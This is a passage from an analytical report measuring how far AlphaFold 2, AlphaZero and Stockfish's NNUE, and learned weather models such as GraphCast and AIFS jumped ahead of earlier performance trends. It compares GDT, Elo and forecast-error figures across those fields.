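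AlphaFold 2, an entirely new program, had a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets at CASP14, according to AlQuraishi. The best prediction scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, and another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. Jumper and colleagues give its median backbone error as 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of amino acids in each protein. With those included, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was about 1.6 Å.

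Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three were for proteins that were parts of larger complexes, and DeepMind's program predicted only single chains. Laboratories had studied the other two proteins by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method often used on flexible proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that one of these two moves between shapes, and that for the other the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's structure did.

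### How many years ahead

Up to 2016, before DeepMind took part, the best score on hard targets rose by about 5 points a year. It then rose by 45 points in four years. At the earlier rate that would have taken nine years, so the two AlphaFold programs together put the field five years ahead of trend. If the trend includes 2018, the rate before AlphaFold 2 is about 6.3 points a year (38 points in six years). AlphaFold 2 added 27 points in two years, which puts it a little over two years ahead.

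AlQuraishi's own forecast supports the lower figure. In 2018 he extrapolated the trend, including AlphaFold 1, and found that the average score could reach about 85 in two more contests, in 2022. The best score on hard targets reached that level in 2020.

Measuring the jump in points understates it, though, because the scale ends at 100 and the last points are the hardest to gain. On the figures above, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank from 80 in 2012 to 60 in 2016, or about 7% a year. At that rate it would have taken another 19 years to fall to 15, but it took four. If the trend includes 2018, the shortfall was shrinking by about 10% a year, and the fall from 42 to 15 would have taken almost ten years instead of two.

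| Measure | Years ahead, trend to 2016 | Years ahead, trend to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| GDT points | 5 | 2 |
| Shortfall from 100 | 15 | 8 |

AlQuraishi's expectations also give the eight-year figure some support. Even after seeing AlphaFold 1, he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, and he wrote of the result, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." AlphaFold 2 was therefore about two years early in getting the overall fold right and seven to nine years early in getting the details right.

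If applied strictly, AI Impacts' rule about single bursts of progress would measure AlphaFold 2 against an older baseline, the nearly flat years from 2002 to 2014, and put it more than two centuries ahead. That figure depends on a difference of about two points between two rough estimates, so it shows little except that the method breaks down when the earlier trend is flat. By 2016, anyone following the field also had good reason to expect faster progress.

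### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold 1 estimated distances and left a separate procedure to build the shape. AlphaFold 2 produces the positions of the atoms directly, so the training software can adjust the whole network to improve the final structure. It works in four steps:

1. Related sequences. The program searches databases for versions of the protein in other organisms. One of the databases, which DeepMind's team built for the purpose, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines the versions up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each version and a column for each position in the chain. It also looks for a few related proteins with known structures to serve as templates.
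2. The Evoformer. This is a network of 48 blocks that refines two tables together. One is the alignment, and the other holds information about each pair of amino acids, such as how close they probably are. In every block, patterns in the alignment update the pair table, and the pair table influences which parts of the alignment receive the most weight. The network also compares amino acids in threes. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, so what the network has found about two sides of a triangle helps it estimate the third.
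3. The structure module. The network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It can break the chain while it does this, which lets it correct one part without having to rearrange everything else. It then works out the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the backbone, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.
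4. Recycling. The program feeds its output back into the Evoformer and repeats the process, so that each pass can correct the one before. Jumper and colleagues followed the predictions through four passes, or 192 blocks in all. For one protein the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging the structure almost to the end.

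During training, the network needs a measure of error that doesn't depend on which way up the protein is. Jumper and colleagues compare the predicted and true structures from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

error = average over all k and i of min(c, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its true position from the same viewpoint, and c is a cap on how much any one error can count. If the network predicts both halves of a protein well but joins them at the wrong angle, the cap limits the penalty, and the network still gets credit for each half. The network also learns how sequences vary by filling in parts of the alignment that are hidden during training.

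DeepMind then had the network learn from its own predictions. A first version, trained on laboratory structures, predicted shapes for about 356,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions it was highly confident in. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from laboratory structures. To stop the new network from copying the old one's answers, they gave it less input, such as shorter pieces of chain and smaller alignments. This procedure considerably improved accuracy. It resembles self-play, except that the rules of Go determine who won, while the only check on a predicted structure was the network's own confidence.

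The team removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to accuracy. Removing two large sequence databases, collected mostly from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, also lowered GDT by 6.1 points on average. Accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

As in Go, much of the method came from neighbouring fields. Attention, an operation that weighs parts of the input against one another, had succeeded in language processing before anyone used it for proteins. AlQuraishi and another group had already built programs that learned to predict structure directly from sequence, although neither was competitive. Training DeepMind's main network took about a week and a half on 128 TPU cores, which AlQuraishi described as a lot of computing by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem.

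### Laboratory data in place of a simulator

GDT gave the field a precise objective, but it is a slightly imperfect measure of what biologists want to know, the protein's shape in a living cell. Many laboratory structures come from crystals, where neighbouring molecules press on one another. In seven CASP14 targets, an assessor examined 105 amino acids that the predictions had placed differently from the experiment and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. For those 64, the prediction may well be nearer to the natural shape.

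Nobody had a usable simulator of protein folding. A computer could calculate the forces between the atoms and let the chain fold, but the calculation is too large even for proteins of moderate size, and the physical models aren't accurate enough. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to turn from pure physics to statistics by around 2010. CASP's organisers still thought that physics would be essential for the last stage of accuracy, and in 2008 they added a category for refining rough predictions using physics. After CASP14, they concluded that this assumption seemed to be wrong. AlphaFold 2 ends with a short physical calculation, but it only corrects impossible bonds and clashes between atoms and doesn't raise the score.

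DeepMind could easily check a prediction only if a laboratory had already determined the protein's structure. These structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited them for decades. DeepMind could generate Go games by the million, but it could not compute a new protein structure that it could be sure was right.

That archive complicates the claim that protein folding had seen little prior investment. If each of the 100,000 structures took one person six months, the total would be 50,000 years of work. Two hundred researchers working on prediction from the first CASP to CASP14 would have put in about 5,000. These are only rough assumptions, but the laboratory work was clearly far larger than the work on prediction methods. Governments had deliberately paid for some of the laboratory work, and AlQuraishi credits the Structural Genomics Initiative,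 an effort to determine structures in bulk, with preparing some of the ground for DeepMind. Even so, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, the archive's more than 50,000 structures of human proteins covered only 35% of the proteins in the human body, and often only a fragment of each.

The archive made the jump possible but can't explain its timing. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by April of that year. Other groups could have used the same archive. The number of known sequences was growing quickly, but this helped every method that relied on evolutionary information, including those of DeepMind's rivals.

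CASP was the clearest case of a fixed public benchmark, with secret answers, outside assessors and a record going back to 1994. AlQuraishi thought it had also slowed the field, because groups kept their discoveries to themselves until the results came out and so learned from one another only once every two years. By his account, Xu's group and Zhang's group together knew enough in 2018 to build a program that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but they worked separately, as competitors. The benchmark may therefore have made progress more uneven as well as easier to measure.

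### The size of the field

AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that dozens of academic groups, with researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds", were working on protein structure prediction. He contrasted this with Go, "which had a handful of researchers working on the problem". DeepMind's team had about ten people at the time. Its contest abstract for AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors.

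The field had a few hundred researchers, which is small by industry standards, and the companies with the most to gain had largely stayed out. AlQuraishi wrote that the large drug companies had spent virtually nothing on methods for predicting structures, although they employed hundreds of thousands of people and some had private archives of structures that rivalled the public one for certain families of proteins. By contrast, he thought a drug company could never suddenly beat everyone at image recognition, because technology companies had invested in it for years.

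The last of the four properties partly holds. Investment in prediction methods was modest but well above the level in Go, and investment in data was heavy. AlphaFold 2 shows that a field with hundreds of experts, a respected contest and decades of work behind it can still jump if the tools that would solve its problem come from another field. AlQuraishi wrote that by the late 2010s protein structure prediction had become almost entirely a machine learning problem, and that few of the academic groups could match DeepMind's experience in machine learning. He gave more weight to how DeepMind organised the work than to its computers. Its researchers stayed for years, had few administrative duties and pursued one goal together, while university groups had constant turnover and needed individual credit.

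### How quickly rivals caught up

Other groups overtook AlphaFold 1 within two years. At CASP14, the automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well as the best entry of any kind had done at CASP13. DeepMind kept its lead with a new program, but the rest of the field had adopted the ideas behind AlphaFold 1.

Other groups closed the gap even faster after CASP14. DeepMind's presentation at the contest gave only a broad outline of its method, and AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk". David Baker's group at the University of Washington, the runner-up in 2020, still built RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group released a preprint before DeepMind published its paper and code in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest. AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that DeepMind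 had planned the code release well in advance, although some people took it as a response to RoseTTAFold. Meta's ESMFold followed, with a database of 617 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*.

The speed of the response suggests that researchers had been held back partly by not knowing whether the problem could be solved. AlQuraishi made a similar point when he said that most of what remained was engineering. Engineering may take years of hard work, but engineers know roughly which pieces have to fit together, and nobody working on protein structures knew that before AlphaFold 2.

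### Progress since 2020

At CASP15, in 2022, the largest gains were in predicting how several proteins fit together in a complex. They came mainly from AlphaFold 2 and programs that other groups had built around it, according to CASP (2026). AlQuraishi estimated that laboratories had solved the structures of perhaps a tenth as many complexes as single proteins. But parts of a single large protein pack together in much the same way as separate proteins do, so a network could learn from both. He had predicted in 2020 that complexes would be easier than single proteins had been.

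The organisers of the 2024 contest, CASP16, describe its results as suggesting a plateau. For single proteins, this was partly because little remained to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no target had a fold that everyone missed, and Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, found barely any room for improvement in the backbone. But more than 30% of the complexes were very difficult, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Most groups relied mainly on DeepMind's later programs, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3.

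The failures are consistent with the method's reliance on alignments. An antibody develops within weeks inside one person or animal, so it leaves no long record of evolving alongside its target, and the alignment contains little useful information. CASP's organisers list other weak spots with the same cause, including viral and parasite proteins with few known relatives. RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complex shapes, is harder still. In 2024, deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods, and both did badly when no similar structure was available.

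For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers focused on these weaknesses, with separate categories for antibodies and other immune complexes, drug molecules, RNA and DNA, and proteins that change shape. 毛 and 杨 (2026) gave the first news of the results on 30 November in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The report gives rankings without scores, so it is unclear whether the plateau has ended. A team can win by choosing well among existing programs' predictions even if none of the programs has improved much.

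An experiment with private data tested whether a shortage of examples is limiting the method. The public archive has more than 200,000 structures, but perhaps only 10,000 of them show a protein bound to a drug-like molecule, according to one participant quoted by Inc. Russia. Five drug companies let researchers train OpenFold3, an open program modelled on AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures that never left the companies' own computers. On a test of 1,056 structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. Boltz-2, a rival trained only on public data, reached about 40%. The work has not yet passed peer review, and outsiders can't freely test the model, but the gain is large for a change in data alone.

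General-purpose AI systems have also begun to work on proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI evaluated its own general models in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* and reported that they matched or beat specialised models on most of the protein tasks it tried, but were clearly weak at predicting complete structures. In December, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether general coding agents could predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

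## Chess: the same kind of game with far more prior work

Protein folding differs from Go in too many ways to isolate the effect of prior investment. Chess is a closer match. Like Go, it has a precise objective and a perfect simulator, and its public rating lists go back decades. But programmers had worked on chess for longer and with better results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes how Alan Turing worked out the moves of an early chess algorithm by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes each. By 1957 a program on an IBM mainframe could play a full game, 11 years before the first Go program. IBM later built a supercomputer for chess. Since 2013 volunteers have lent their computers to test changes to Stockfish, a leading open-source program, and by November 2026 the tests had used 20,900 years of processor time. If prior investment makes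 progress smooth, chess should have smaller jumps than Go.

### The Swedish rating list

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against one another on standard computers and published their Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* takes the top rating at the end of each year up to 2018 and assumes a straight-line trend. The largest jump it finds is about four years, in 2008, well below the group's ten-year minimum. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year, and then rose 303 points in 2008, a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

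In 2008 a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time as the association moved its top programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory. Grace noted that the average program on the list gained 120 points at about that time, which suggests how much of the rise came from hardware. Subtracting 120 points leaves Rybka about two years ahead of trend. The top rating then hardly moved for five years, and by 2013 it was below the old trend line.

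### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. It was never on the Swedish list, because it ran on a supercomputer with 480 specialised processors that examined 200 million positions a second. The top program on the list at the end of 1997 was rated 2,418. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), no program on the list passed the best human rating, Kasparov's 2,851, until Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006. If Deep Blue played at a 2,851 level in 1997, it was about eight years ahead of the trend for ordinary computers.

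IBM's hardware can account for that lead. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power goes with about 242 more Elo points in chess, and Deep Blue's designers had planned on about 200 for the same increase. At those rates, a machine with 60 to 150 times the power of an ordinary computer would close the gap between the list's leader and Kasparov. Deep Blue might not have been ahead of other programs given the same amount of computing.

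AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue may also have been weaker than Kasparov, because a match win doesn't establish a higher rating. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The 1997 match became famous because a computer had beaten the world champion. But a program that improves steadily will eventually pass the champion's level, and its progress in that year may be ordinary.

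### How AlphaZero learned chess

Most chess programs, including Deep Blue and the Stockfish of 2017, combined a handwritten evaluation with a fast search. The evaluation is a weighted sum of features that experts chose, such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns. Alpha-beta search looks ahead and skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level. If one reply to a second move wins White's queen, the program can drop the second move without checking the other replies.

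DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, replaced both parts with the neural network and tree search of AlphaGo Zero. The company trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go, but used the same network design and almost the same settings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the few changes this required. AlphaGo Zero's network estimated the chance of winning, but chess and shogi games can be drawn, so AlphaZero's network estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as zero. AlphaGo Zero also learned from rotated and reflected copies of each Go position, which gave it eight training examples from one position. DeepMind dropped these copies because pawns move in only one direction, so rotating a chess position changes which moves are legal.

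A network that looks for the same local patterns everywhere on the board suits Go better than chess. The rules of Go are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring stones, whereas in chess a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al.). The full training took about nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs producing the self-play games.

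### The dispute over the Stockfish match

In the first match AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. By the Elo formula, its 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad objected that both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on critical positions. He also said that the version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with too little memory and more search threads than its developers had properly tested. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. AlphaZero did use hardware on that scale for training, but it played the match on one machine with four TPUs.

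DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a longer match the following year. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of about 57% corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier figure. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%.

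Nobody could equalise the hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and DeepMind built AlphaZero to run on them. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it still won. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports that the program also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, but its lead over a year-old version of Stockfish equalled only one to two years of ordinary progress.

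### Stockfish adopts a neural network

Volunteers trained an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, along the same lines. In early 2019 it lost the championship final to Stockfish by one point in 100 games. Leela relied on graphics processors, though, and examined far fewer positions than Stockfish.

Shogi programmers had already designed a network, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), that ran quickly on ordinary processors. A typical chess move changes only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so the program recalculates only the parts of the network that depend on them. Stockfish's developers trained their version on the evaluations of millions of positions and replaced the handwritten evaluation with it, but kept the alpha-beta search. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new program examined half as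 many positions per second as the old one but 500 times as many as Leela.

In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games. Copeland put the gain over the previous release at more than 100 points, or about two years of normal improvement in a month. A separate test discussed in a forum thread, *SPCC*, found a gain of 112 points, and one commenter thought the old program would need about three years to catch up. By 2023, the network had improved further, and the handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker when the developers removed it, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The decades of work on search remained useful, and Stockfish has won every season of the championship since the middle of 2020.

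### The ratings after 2018

Little of this progress appears on the Swedish list. The top rating was 3,502 at the end of 2018 and 3,529 a year later. In 2020 Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, raised it by 44 points to 3,573, which is less than an average year's progress. In May 2023 a version of Leela became the first program above 3,600, with a rating of 3,610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The top rating had risen by 108 points in about four and a half years, a gain that would have taken two years at the old rate.

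The table uses that rate, 57 points a year, throughout.

| Advance | Gain in Elo points | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 510 over the list's 1996 leader | 8 at most |
| Rybka 3 and new hardware, 2008 | 303 | 4 |
| AlphaZero, first match, 2017 | 100 | 1 |
| AlphaZero, longer match, 2018 | 52 | 0 |
| Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | 93 to 112 | 2 |
| Top of the Swedish list, 2018 to May 2023 | 108 | 2 to 3 behind |

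Stockfish's own tests and the Swedish list differ partly because of the length of the games. The developers' main test gave each side about ten seconds per game, while the Swedish association allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). Programs with more time make fewer mistakes and draw more often. In the developers' tests, the share of draws rose from 45% to 61% when they doubled the time and used eight threads instead of one.

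### Draws, hardware and handwritten rules

Draws may hide a large part of AlphaZero's lead. Many experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so even a much better program can't win often against a strong one. In the longer match, 161 games had a winner, and AlphaZero won 155 of them. In a game without draws, winning that share would mean a lead of about 565 points instead of 52.

Shogi gives a fairer estimate of AlphaZero's lead because draws are rare. AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program, a lead of about 400 points. In chess, a lead that large would have put AlphaZero about six years ahead of trend. That estimate is probably too high, since shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions and may have had more room to improve. Shogi also suits the network about as poorly as chess does, so a poor fit is unlikely to explain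 AlphaZero's small lead in chess. Draws can't explain the smooth rise in chess ratings in the 1980s and 1990s, because programs were then much further from perfect play.

The Swedish list tests programs on standard hardware, so it left out Deep Blue and AlphaZero, the two most famous advances in computer chess. This makes the list a poor guide to what a company with special chips could achieve. The hardware rule doesn't explain why AlphaZero's lead was small, because DeepMind measured that lead in direct matches where AlphaZero used its own hardware.

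The effect of handwritten evaluation is harder to separate from that of prior investment. *Learning to Play* reports that handwritten rules worked well in chess and shogi, but not in Go. A neural network therefore had to improve on a good evaluation in chess, but in Go it replaced random playouts. This fits the finding by Thompson and colleagues that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go, which leaves more room in Go for new methods. These are correlations, however, and some of the variation attributed to computing power is probably due to software that improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. The best program on a similar machine in 1993 had a rating of only 2,235, so later software added about 600 points.

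### How much prior investment explains

AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of trend in Go, while AlphaZero was at most one year ahead in chess, a difference of at least nine years. If draws hid as much of AlphaZero's lead as the shogi result allows, they explain about five of those years. That leaves four years as a reasonable minimum for the effect of prior work, including the handwritten evaluation it produced. If draws hid very little, prior work could explain nearly all nine.

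Decades of work on chess had produced an evaluation and a search that already played far above human level, which left AlphaZero less to add. More spending on Go would not necessarily have had the same effect, because a larger effort to write an evaluation by hand might still have failed. Prior investment therefore seems to reduce later jumps mainly when it has produced methods that work, and the number of people or years spent on a problem is only a rough guide to whether it has.

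## Weather forecasting: a precise score in a large, well-funded field

Chess suggests that decades of successful work leave less room for a jump, but it is only one game. Weather forecasting offers a test outside games. Forecasters can score their predictions exactly, every day and for free, by comparing them with the weather that followed. Governments have funded the work for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which dates from 1975, runs one of the largest supercomputer systems in Europe, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020). In 2022, neural networks from small teams began to match and then beat its forecasts.

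### How physics-based forecasts work

A physics-based forecast starts from today's weather and calculates forward. The computer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point. It uses the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate each value a few minutes later, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. By 2015, such models covered about half a billion points at each step, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). Many clouds and thunderstorms are smaller than the gaps between points, so modellers add formulas for their average effect.

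The calculation needs a complete picture of the starting weather, but satellites, aircraft and weather stations leave gaps. Forecasters fill them using data assimilation, in which software takes a short forecast from a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit the new observations. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow from day to day, so centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 40 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble bring rain to Paris on Friday, the chance of rain is about 80%.

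Forecasters then compare the forecast with the analysis for the day in question, or directly with observations. A common score is the root-mean-square error:

error = √(average of (f − a)²)

Here f is the forecast value at a point and a is the actual value. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 4 °C counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 °C. Another common score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well the forecast departures from normal weather match the real ones. A score above 60% indicates a useful forecast, and a score above 80% indicates a very accurate one. Researchers usually apply both scores to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5 km up, because this height shows the large weather systems.

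Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths, a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980, a gain of four days in 40 years. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere improved faster. They had scored well below those for the northern hemisphere but caught up after 1999, when centres learned to make better use of satellite data.

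### Learning from reconstructed weather

Learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since the mid-twentieth century. ECMWF made this reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running the data assimilation of the physics-based model it used in 2016 over decades of old observations. ERA5 gives a value for every point on the grid, including places where nobody was measuring.

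A learned model contains no equations of physics. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as the new starting point, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022, *GraphCast*) trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals. They scored its forecasts by squared error, at first over single steps and later over chains of up to 12, so that the network learned to keep its errors from building up.

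### From Keisler to AIFS

Keisler, working alone, trained the model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) on one GPU in five and a half days, for about $370. The network passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh that covers the globe evenly. In tests on 2020 weather, it was generally better than the main American physics-based model and somewhat worse than ECMWF's. The comparison used a coarse grid, with points about 110 km apart, and starting conditions from ERA5, which could include observations made up to 12 hours after the forecast's start time. Keisler roughly corrected for this by counting each forecast as six hours shorter than it was.

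In November 2022 the Chinese company Huawei announced Pangu-Weather, an AI forecasting model. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Pangu-Weather* that its error in predicting the 500-hectopascal height five days ahead was 296.7, or about 30 metres. The error was 333.7 (34 metres) for ECMWF's physics-based model and 462.5 (47 metres) for FourCastNet, a learned model from earlier that year. Huawei trained separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A seven-day forecast therefore takes seven steps, compared with 28 for FourCastNet, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Other researchers had recently written that AI would need "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" before it could beat physics-based forecasts.

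GraphCast followed a month later, after about four weeks of training on 32 TPUs. Lam and colleagues tested it against HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 measures that Huawei had reported. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute on one TPU, compared with about an hour for HRES on a supercomputer.

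These models each produce a single forecast. GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, produces an ensemble of forecasts. Its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based system.

ECMWF began running other groups' learned models in 2023 and soon built its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF trained it on ERA5 and then on more recent operational analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). The model went into daily operation in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. For rainfall, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra lead time.

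### How many years ahead

ECMWF compares its learned model with a physics-based model of the same date, which has also kept improving, so the years ahead of trend can be calculated without subtracting elapsed time. At the trend of one day per decade, half a day of extra lead time equals five years of progress. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts the learned models' lead at about a third of a day in the upper air, or a little over three years. ECMWF's physics-based model leads those of other national centres by a similar margin.

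Other measures give larger figures. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, shows that errors in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up have fallen 40% since 1985, or about 1.3% a year. AIFS reduced them by a further 10%. Near the ground, the physics-based model improved by about 1% a year, and AIFS added a further improvement of 10 to 15%. For wave height, AIFS gained about a day of forecast skill, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).

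| Measure | Gain over the physics-based model | Earlier rate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-air lead time | a third of a day | 1 day per decade | 3 |
| Temperature error, 1.5 km up | 10% | 1.3% a year | 8 |
| Temperature error, near the ground | 10 to 15% | 1% a year | 10 to 16 |
| Rainfall lead time | half a day to a day | 1 day per decade (assumed) | 5 to 10 |
| Wave height lead time | about a day | 1 day per decade (assumed) | 10 |

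The upper-air figure deserves the most weight because the trend of one day per decade describes the upper air. Physics-based forecasts improved more slowly near the ground, so a similar gain there equals more years of progress at the earlier pace.

Pangu-Weather's later record also suggests that its lead was short. Its five-day error was 11% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, equal to about nine years of progress at 1.3% a year. Yet by 2025 the ECMWF model had slightly overtaken it. Haiden and colleagues found that learned models fall behind unless they are retrained on recent analyses, so ageing training data may explain some of Pangu-Weather's decline. Even so, ordinary progress would hardly have erased a nine-year lead in three years. GraphCast's lead at release was probably also smaller than its headline result, because Lam and colleagues ran the main test on 2018 weather,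 against that year's HRES. On 2021 weather, the same network was only "competitive".

The gain in computing efficiency was much larger. The American weather agency, NOAA, now runs a learned model that uses 0.3% of the computing its physics-based model needs for a 16-day forecast, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. That is a reduction of about 330 times, or a little more than eight halvings. If the cost of computing halves every two years, cheaper hardware alone would take about 17 years to provide the same saving. The 0.3% leaves out the computing for training and for the starting analysis, but centres that run many forecasts a day need to train a model only occasionally.

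### Blurred forecasts and extreme weather

Squared error favors forecasts that hedge. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and lower the air pressure there by 20 units. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 units in both towns, so the average squared error is 200 per town. A forecast of a 10-unit drop in both towns is always wrong by 10, so its squared error is only 100, even though it describes weather that cannot happen. The average of an ensemble of forecasts has the same advantage, according to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), an updated public benchmark for learned forecasts.

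Lam and colleagues tested whether blurring explained GraphCast's results. They smoothed the forecasts of both GraphCast and HRES by whatever amount gave each the lowest error, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the measures. Blurring therefore explains few of its wins, though it may explain more of the margin by which it won. AIFS forecasts are also too smooth at scales below 1,000 km, where weather fronts fade as the forecast goes on, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*.

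Ensembles give a fairer comparison because their usual score also depends on whether the forecasts spread out by the right amount. Haiden reports that, by this score, the ensemble version of AIFS reduced errors by up to 15% for temperature near the ground and up to 10% for temperature 1.5 km up. Blurring therefore doesn't explain all of the gain.

For extreme weather, the results depend on the event. AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model, but it tends to make the storms too weak. In tests of extreme heat, GraphCast predicted better than HRES five and ten days ahead but worse at 12 hours. The ensemble version of AIFS typically makes 10 to 20% fewer large temperature errors in winter, but the single AIFS forecast does worse than the physics-based model in mountainous areas. A forecaster deciding whether to evacuate a coast would need both kinds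 of model, since the storm's path and strength both matter.

### Dependence on physics-based models

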